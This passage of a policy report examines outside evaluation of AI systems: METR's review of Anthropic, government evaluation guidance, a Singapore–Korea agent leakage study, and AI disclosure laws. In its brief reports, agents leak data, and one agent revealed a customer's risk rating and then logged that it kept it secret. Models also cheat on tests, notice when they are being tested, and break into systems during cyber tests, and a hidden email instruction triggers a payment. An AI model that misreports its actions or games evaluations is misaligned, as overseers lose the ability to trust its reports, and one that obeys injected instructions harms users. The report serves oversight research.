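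Readers may trust Anthropic more because METR has examined it, even if they have learned nothing they can check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement could even help the company avoid real oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

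The arguments for redacting evidence don't give readers a reason to trust the reviewer who saw it in full. Anthropic argues that disclosure could help attackers and competitors, and Brundage and colleagues add that much of the evidence needs experts to interpret it. Without redaction, there would also often be no outside review.

METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested that Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold. It also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97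 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, and outsiders would have had little chance of learning this without METR.

METR has shown that it will contradict a developer in public, but evaluators with less money or a greater need for the next contract might not. Readers also can't tell whether an evaluator softened its criticism to keep its access. A favourable verdict should therefore count for less than a critical one when the supporting evidence is hidden, because the developer had a motive to remove unfavourable evidence.

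Some people at METR share part of the concern. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra wants them to publish as much evidence as they can, so outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and rival companies can copy what works. Cotra also thinks it is too early to concentrate on verification, since companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to confirm or refute. Here Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about priorities. An auditor can confirm that Marlow's developer ran every test in its policy, but if nobody knows which tests would reveal a dangerous tendency, better experiments would be more useful than a clean audit.

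Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Evidence about the speed of research is probably harder to disclose, because it may reveal methods that rivals could use. An evaluator that sees the full text can also judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, considering the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the stated reasons.

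### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even a well-supported finding does not improve safety if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies respond to such findings. It drew 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of them as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and could count as a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

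Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the authors found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The authors documented some influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

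The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, so it isn't the share they ignored. If a researcher showed that a hidden instruction in an email could trigger a payment, and Marlow's developer fixed the problem in its next update without mentioning the researcher, the study would count this as no response. Companies may have fixed many problems this way, particularly security flaws they didn't want to publicize. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also takes judgement. The study rightly concludes only that there is little public evidence that developers consistently act on outside findings in a way others can verify.

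Not knowing how a developer responded to a finding is still a serious problem for anyone relying on outside evaluation. A customer who reads about the payment flaw can't tell whether the developer fixed it, decided it was harmless or never read the report. Researchers who compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Some of this already happens voluntarily. When METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it published its recommendations and described how OpenAI had followed them up.

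## What government evaluators agree on and what they leave open

Results from different evaluators are hard to compare unless their methods are similar. Nine countries and the European Union have been working on shared methods and now agree in some detail on how to run a benchmark. They have not yet published joint guidance on testing an agent such as Marlow, or on deciding whether its results are good enough.

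### The International Network

These governments work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the Network in 2026, says in its statement *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the Network has refocused on the science behind evaluations.

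China and India are not members of the Network. Its evaluators can still test Chinese models, especially those with open weights, but China's own evaluators have no say in the shared methods. India did host the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where Network members arranged to meet.

Members also have different reasons for taking part. AISI emphasises trust in AI and confident adoption. The US participates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims. The second aim probably makes Chinese membership less likely.

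### Eight agreements and five open questions

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, along with people from industry and other technical organisations. The following February, the Network published eight areas of agreement:

| Principle | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what the test is for before running it, and state this in the report |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices so that others can replicate the results |
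| A set-up that suits the purpose | Choose between measuring best performance and ordinary use, and adjust prompts and settings to match |
| Quality assurance | Look for serious problems, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation, and its elicitation, on its own |
| Understandable findings | Make the main results clear to non-specialists without dropping the technical detail |
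| Validity | Estimate uncertainty and make the test resemble real use |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether performance and safeguards hold up in different places |

Few evaluators would object to any of these. They are useful as a minimum standard, but they don't specify which tests an institute should run or what scores should cause concern.

The Network also listed five questions on which its members and industry had not settled:

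- **Should evaluators use risk models?** A risk model is a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. It ties a test to a concrete scenario, but some evaluations, such as public benchmarks of general ability, don't measure risk at all.
- **What should evaluators prioritise?** They have limited money, staff and time, and thorough elicitation uses a lot of all three.
- **What information should they share?** Openness about methods can help other people reproduce a dangerous capability.
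- **How flexible should report templates be?** A rigid template may not suit every kind of test.
- **How should they test whole systems?** Members agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but not on the best way to do it.

Some of these open questions limit what the agreements can achieve. For instance, members agree that reports should let others replicate the results, but they haven't agreed on what information to share. They also agree that templates help, but reports will still be hard to compare if every institute can rewrite the template.

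Three members published their own answers in July, which AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute, INESIA, recommends first working out what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then running light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote the reporting principles discussed earlier, which let evaluators withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) focuses on applications because people encounter AI through them. It covers building realistic test environments and measuring both the result and how the system reaches it. AISI's summary lists no member's paper on risk models or templates.

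### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance in time for a July meeting in Seoul. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators using existing tests in which a program or another language model marks the answers. For example, an evaluator might want to know how well the model inside Marlow recognises fraudulent invoices.

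The evaluator first sets an **objective**, which depends on whose decision the test will inform. A bank deciding whether to buy Marlow may want it to catch every fake invoice, even if it sometimes flags genuine ones. A small shop may prefer to miss some fakes rather than have genuine invoices flagged, so the two would need different scoring rules.

The evaluator next defines the **construct**, the specific ability that the test should measure. "Understands fraud" is too vague to test, so a better construct would be "notices when the bank details on an English-language invoice differ from the supplier's usual ones." This wording also makes clear that the result won't apply to invoices in Korean. The evaluator should measure sub-skills separately, so that trouble reading a scanned document isn't mistaken for trouble spotting fraud.

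The evaluator then **chooses a benchmark** by surveying the public ones and ruling out any that are so easy or so hard that the models score alike. It should read some of the questions, check how the designers validated them, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training. The Network also warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to favour tasks that a machine can mark easily, such as the multiple-choice fraud quiz discussed earlier. An evaluator that automates marking should compare a sample of the marks with human judgements.

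The **protocol** is the full test procedure: which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to run the model and how to mark its answers. It should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and stay within budget.

During **elicitation**, the evaluator must not tune its prompts and settings on the questions it will use for the final score. The Network calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests looking closely at two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the benchmark and keeping the rest for the final test.

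This prevents an inflated score but makes the result less precise. On a 100-question benchmark, the evaluator might have 25 questions left after tuning. If the model answers 20 of them correctly, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, compared with about 8 if it had the same success rate on all 100. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. But many specialised benchmarks are small, and their users will have to accept a biased score, accept an imprecise one, or write more questions.

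The evaluator should run the test in small batches first to catch mistakes early. It should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the marker's decisions, along with the exact versions and settings. In the earlier example, Marlow's developer couldn't reconstruct its fraud test because it had saved none of this.

Debugging continues throughout the evaluation. The model may have cheated by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. It may also have remarked that it was being tested, which the evaluator should report. Or the company running the model may have used a compressed version that performs worse than the original.

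To catch a degraded model, the Network recommends checking that results on the first few questions are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's. But a check of five questions can reveal only severe faults, because a model that gets 80% right overall would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. Evaluators could also introduce bias by looking harder for errors when their result differs from the developer's than when it matches.

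### Why scoring must be uniform but prompts can vary

The guidance has different rules for grading answers and for producing them. It says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. Otherwise, a model could score higher because its grader was more lenient.

Evaluators can vary prompts and settings between models because the same prompt may suit one model better than another. If one model does best with a short instruction and another needs a worked example, the second may fail a task it can do when both get the short instruction. Missing that ability would be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker could try the worked example. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular prompt works better with a particular model should hold prompts and settings constant.

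When prompts can vary, an evaluator might spend two weeks finding the best prompt for one model and an afternoon on another, and the gap between their scores will then partly reflect the extra work. The Network tells evaluators to document each change and its effect, which lets readers see the imbalance. But it doesn't require equal effort, so two institutes could both follow the guidance and still report different scores for the same model.

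### What the July guidance leaves out

The guidance mostly concerns tests of what a model can do. It excludes several other kinds of testing, including most of those that a Marlow customer would care about:

| Outside the guidance | What it would show about Marlow |
|---|---|
| Safeguard tests | Whether an attacker can get past its filters |
| Agent tests | Whether it completes a payment correctly over many steps |
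| Tests of behavioural tendencies | How often it misleads the user about what it has done |
| Human uplift studies | Whether staff catch more fraud with it than without it |
| Interpretation of results | Whether its score is good enough to release it |

The guidance also leaves out expert assessments of professional work, open-ended trials in real settings and advice on building new tests. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents. For the rest, it refers evaluators to other sources, including METR's protocol for testing agents. Agents are a priority for its next guidance.

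The most important gap for policy may be that the guidance doesn't explain how to interpret results. Two governments could run the same test correctly, both get 62%, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is safe to release. The guidance wouldn't help them resolve the disagreement. Starting with measurement may still make sense, because governments can't sensibly agree on a threshold for a score that none of them can reproduce.

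The US has started to fill some of the gaps alone. On 24 November NIST published a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), the announcement of the draft, uses "SI" where the Network writes "AI". A NIST bulletin about another document in the same series expands "SI" as "Super Intelligence" (NIST, 2026). Readers comparing American and international guidance will have to check whether the two terms cover the same systems.

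NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for testing whole systems, in which an organisation designs the assessment around its own goals. The comment period closed on 6 October. A customised test may well suit a particular hospital or bank better than a standard one, but its results will be harder to compare with other organisations' results.

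### The US draft behind the guidance

The Network built its guidance largely on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and refers evaluators to it for more detail at almost every step. But AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the first public version in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. There was no sign of a final version by early December.

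The US draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two parts. For analysis, evaluators can use the US draft or NIST AI 800-3, which applies a family of statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. Better statistics can show how much confidence to place in a score of 62%, but not whether that score is acceptable.

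Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that current benchmarks measure almost nothing but accuracy, and that NIST should give equal attention to reliability. Two versions of Marlow could each complete 70% of payment tasks. One might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100 and fail at the other 30, so its developer could identify those 30 and block them. The other might have a 70% chance of success at every task. It would complete any given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time, and nobody could predict which payment would fail. A single benchmark run would give both versions about the same score.

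The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They therefore want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to reword the instructions, introduce technical faults, ask the model how confident it is, and record how much damage each failure would do.

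These findings are preliminary and cover few benchmarks, and the researchers were recommending measures they had developed themselves. Still, the two Marlows show that the main point doesn't depend on the researchers' measures. NIST's draft discusses repeated trials, but mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Network took a similar approach in its July guidance. That guidance doesn't cover agents, but lists the Princeton research as further reading on them.

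### One test in two countries

Singapore and South Korea have jointly tested AI agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports on whether agents expose private information during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In one scenario, an assistant must schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it works from mention that its employer is considering suing that company.

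Each country's AI safety institute wrote six scenarios, and both institutes ran all 12. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on each of the same three models, for 720 runs in total, and both used the same scoring criteria. A fourth model played the user and scored the results. Each scenario had five to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness (did the agent invite the right people?) and some for safety (did it keep the possible lawsuit out of the emails to the other company?).

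The institutes built their test environments separately. Singapore used simulated or locally run tools, while Korea connected some scenarios to live services such as Slack. In Singapore's version, the simulated user talked to the agent directly, but in Korea's version, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The institutes also set different limits on how long a run could last.

| Scenarios | Model | Fully correct and safe runs, Singapore | Fully correct and safe runs, Korea | Correctness criteria met, Singapore | Correctness criteria met, Korea |
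|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 89.7% | 74.2% |

The institutes agreed fairly well on how often an agent did everything right. Five of the six pairs of results are within five percentage points, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. The sixth pair, for Model B on Singapore's scenarios, was 58.3% in one environment and 35.0% in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time in a single comparison, but is more likely to produce one across six.

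They agreed less about correctness. On Korea's scenarios, Model B scored highest and Model A lowest in Singapore's results, while Model A scored highest and Model C lowest in Korea's. Some of this difference may come from how they treated unfinished runs. Singapore excluded 17 runs of these scenarios because they reached its limit. None of Korea's runs reached its limit, but 15 met no correctness criteria, and Korea counted them. If Singapore had scored its excluded runs as zero, Model C's correctness would have fallen from 89.7% to 79.0%, much closer to Korea's 74.2%. The three models would then have had 12, 20 and 10 fully correct and safe runs out of 60 in Singapore, almost the same as the 12, 19 and 11 in Korea. So evaluators who use the same scoring criteria also need to agree on which runs to score.

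Baek and colleagues concluded that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same scenarios. This fits the correctness scores but is perhaps a little pessimistic about the other results. The institutes changed several parts of the environment at once, so the experiment can't show which changes caused the remaining differences.

Both institutes found that an agent can do its job well and still leak information. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but never met all the safety criteria. In Korea's runs, they met more than 90% of the correctness criteria but fewer than 60% of the safety criteria. Model B met every safety criterion in both institutes' runs.

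An agent can also look safe because it failed early. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in one. The institutes marked safety criteria as not applicable when the agent didn't get far enough to be tested on them, and left them out of the safety score. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, this removed 2.5% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's, so the safety score from Korea's runs covers less of the test.

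People checked a tenth of the automated marking and agreed with 99.3% of the individual decisions in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. They also read the transcripts and found problems that might not show in a final answer. In a refund scenario, an agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, told the customer the rating, and then recorded that it had kept the rating secret.

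The published results identify the models only as A, B and C. Customers therefore can't use the results to choose an agent, and a third institute would have to ask Singapore or Korea for the models' names before repeating the test on them.

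## What laws require developers to disclose

The Network's guidance is voluntary, so each government decides for itself whether developers must test their systems and who sees the results. The laws are fragmented in five ways:

- which developers and systems they cover
- what the developer must test
- what it must disclose
- who receives the information
- what happens if the developer breaks the rules or the system does badly

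Any one of these differences can change what the public learns. If Marlow's developer had to give the same test report to two governments and only one required developers to publish it, the public would depend entirely on that government's law to see the report. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a taxonomy for comparing AI laws in this way, partly because detailed studies of single laws go out of date quickly.

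Counting laws is easier but less informative. If many governments copied one law, the count would be high, but a developer could comply everywhere with a single set of documents. A count also gives a duty to label AI images the same weight as a duty to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and it doesn't show whether anyone enforces either.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

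The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, a developer that puts one on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, along with the test results. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

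Developers have to publish only the training summary, which contains no evaluation results. Companies that build on the model have no explicit right to those results either, because the Act's minimum list of what they must receive (Annex XII) includes the model's architecture, inputs and licence, but not its evaluation results.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks meant to expose its weaknesses, and document the results. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't name any benchmark or set a passing score.

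Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties under the Act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a Model Report on each model, normally by the time they release the model. In the report, they explain which risks they tested for, what they found and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must consider at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, for example if the model is about as safe as one they have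 already assessed.

The Code also requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is right for the test itself. If Marlow's model had seen the questions in training, its 62% on the virology test would lack this.
- **External validity** means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Marlow's multiple-choice quiz on payment fraud would probably fail here.
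- **Reproducibility** means that someone else could use the same method and materials and get a consistent result.

These requirements address many of the weaknesses in developers' own tests, but it may not yet be possible to guarantee external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test, because models can often distinguish tests from real use.

Under the Code, signatories also disclose much more to the AI Office than to the public. They publish only summaries of their framework and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries. A developer could therefore give the AI Office everything it needs to rerun a test, but publish only a single paragraph about the result.

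### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's law firm represents developers in the EU and saw the process from their side. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September.

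On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does have that power, but most of the enforcement on record has consisted of asking questions.

Some of those questions concern cybersecurity tests in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews reporting.

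Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty may be that its rules for general-purpose models cover those on the EU market, while the break-ins happened during tests. If so, the answer could depend on which versions were on sale in Europe, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission wouldn't comment on that.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

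Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. This seems to be the main weakness of the EU system. The Commission has the right to evaluate a model itself, but that right is of little use without people who can evaluate models well.

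Any fines could take years to impose. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine after any of six kinds of investigative step, up to a maximum of ten years. The rules would also let companies under investigation see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

### California, New York and Illinois

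California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish much more about risk than EU law does, but gives officials less power. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce "catastrophic risk", use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers of frontier models need only publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

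Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which would help an investigator much later.

SB 53 doesn't specify any tests, so how much a developer has to do depends largely on what its own framework promises. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If Marlow sent $5,000 from each of a thousand customers to the wrong accounts, the loss would be $5 million, or 0.5% of the threshold. Other laws might help those customers, but SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to test for the fault or report it.

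Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, which may show how many incidents occurred but not which products were involved.

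New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says SB 53 was "replicated" in New York. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million for each violation in California.

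Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier bill, SB 315, in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites it, along with the California and New York laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as a sign of consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. These states seem to agree on the document they want, but its contents may not be comparable across developers. Two developers could both comply with SB 53 while using different biology tests, thresholds and amounts of elicitation.

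### Supporters and critics of the state laws

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach California took in SB 53. They argue that acting early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. Later laws can then draw on what officials learn. Some contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the California office that receives the incident reports.

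Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The text of SB 53 mostly supports this criticism. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, but doesn't require an audit or give an agency routine access to test records. If Marlow's developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the transparency report might not reveal it. Singer and colleagues partly agree. They call the law a first step and say California must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

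The R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, makes the opposite complaint. It includes RAISE in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state measures that it blames for paperwork, unclear reporting requirements and other burdens. That criticism covers ten very different measures, so it is weak evidence about RAISE. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump likewise warned that a patchwork of 50 regimes would be hardest on start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The warning may be fair for AI laws in general, but few start-ups would reach RAISE's revenue threshold of $500 million.

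For the companies that the frontier laws cover, the cost of complying in several states depends on how much the laws differ. Publishing one framework that satisfies both California and New York should be cheap for OpenAI. Running different tests for each state would cost much more, but neither law requires that.

### China, South Korea and Japan

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* explains that rules from 2021 required providers that could shape public opinion to register their algorithms and disclose essential technical details to the authorities. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended these requirements to services offered to the public, such as chatbots. A provider whose service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment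 and file its algorithm.

China's requirements for that assessment are unusually specific. Under technical requirements that China issued in 2024 and later turned into a national standard, a provider must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing nearly everything.

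These thresholds define failure, which neither the AI Act nor SB 53 does. But most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so a pass reveals little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's control. Providers also don't have to publish their results.

According to Simpson's *Global AI law and policy tracker highlights and takeaways*, China's labelling rules generally require providers to mark AI-generated content with both visible and hidden labels. These labels identify the content as AI-generated but don't include information about how the system was tested.

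South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. If a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further criteria, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents and send the results to the science ministry, but doesn't have to publish them. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

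Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires no tests and sets no fines. Simpson calls it "light touch" regulation that encourages companies to cooperate with the government, which can publicly name those that use AI to violate human rights.

| | Who is covered | What they must test | What they must publish | What officials receive | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks | Training summary, and sometimes summaries of the framework and Model Report | Test documentation, Model Reports and serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restriction or recall |
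| California | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | Framework and summaries of results | Incidents and summaries of internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
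| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Answers in 31 risk categories, with pass marks | Content labels and basic information about the service | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
| South Korea | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | Risks throughout the system's life | Notices to users and content labels | Results of the safety work | Corrective orders and fines of up to 30 million won |
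| Japan | Companies that develop or use AI | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Cooperation with government inquiries | Advice or public naming |

### One model in three markets

Suppose that Marlow's developer trains a new model, Marlow-2, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has $2 billion in annual revenue, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and releases Marlow-2 as a chatbot in the EU, California and China on the same day. (In reality, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in China.)

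| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and any other systemic risk it identifies | Catastrophic risks, as its own framework sets out | At least 1,000 answers across 31 risks, plus questions to refuse and to answer |
| File | Notice that the model passes the 10²⁵ threshold, its framework, a Model Report and any serious incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use and any critical incidents | Security assessment and algorithm filing |
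| Publish | Training summary, and summaries of its framework and Model Report where necessary | Full framework and transparency report, with redactions | Labels on content, the filing number and a basic explanation of the service |
| What the public can read | Those summaries and the Commission's list of models with systemic risk | Those two documents and, later, anonymised incident statistics | Those notices and the official list of approved services |

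The developer could use one good biology test in both the EU and California. The Chinese assessment would need a separate set of questions, and a high score on it would do little to satisfy the AI Office.

The public would learn the most about the risk tests from the transparency report required in California, which might disclose that Marlow-2 scored below the developer's biology threshold and that an outside evaluator had helped. But SB 53 requires only summaries, so the developer could leave out the prompts, the settings and a sample question. The AI Office might have all of these in the Model Report. The Chinese authorities would know whether the chatbot had passed their test, but the public would see only that it was on the approved list.

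People in Berlin or Beijing could also read the California report if they could reach the website, so one strict publication rule can help people in many countries without any agreement between governments. Information that only officials receive doesn't have this effect. Californians can't read a test report that the EU keeps confidential, however good it is.

If training had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations instead, Marlow-2 would still exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but would no longer count as a frontier model under California law. The developer wouldn't have to publish a framework or transparency report under that law, so the public would lose its best source of information, although the AI Office would still receive the Model Report. The Chinese duties wouldn't change, because they depend on the service.

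Six weeks after launch, the developer connects the payment service. The agent could now lose customers' money in a new way, but the change doesn't involve a new model or an obvious catastrophic or systemic risk. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a new transparency report, and the Code probably wouldn't require the developer to test for wrong payments. Laws designed around dangerous models can leave an ordinary failure of a deployed agent largely undocumented.

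### The main federal bill

The United States has no comparable federal law, but Congress is considering several bills that would set national rules and override some state laws. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026.

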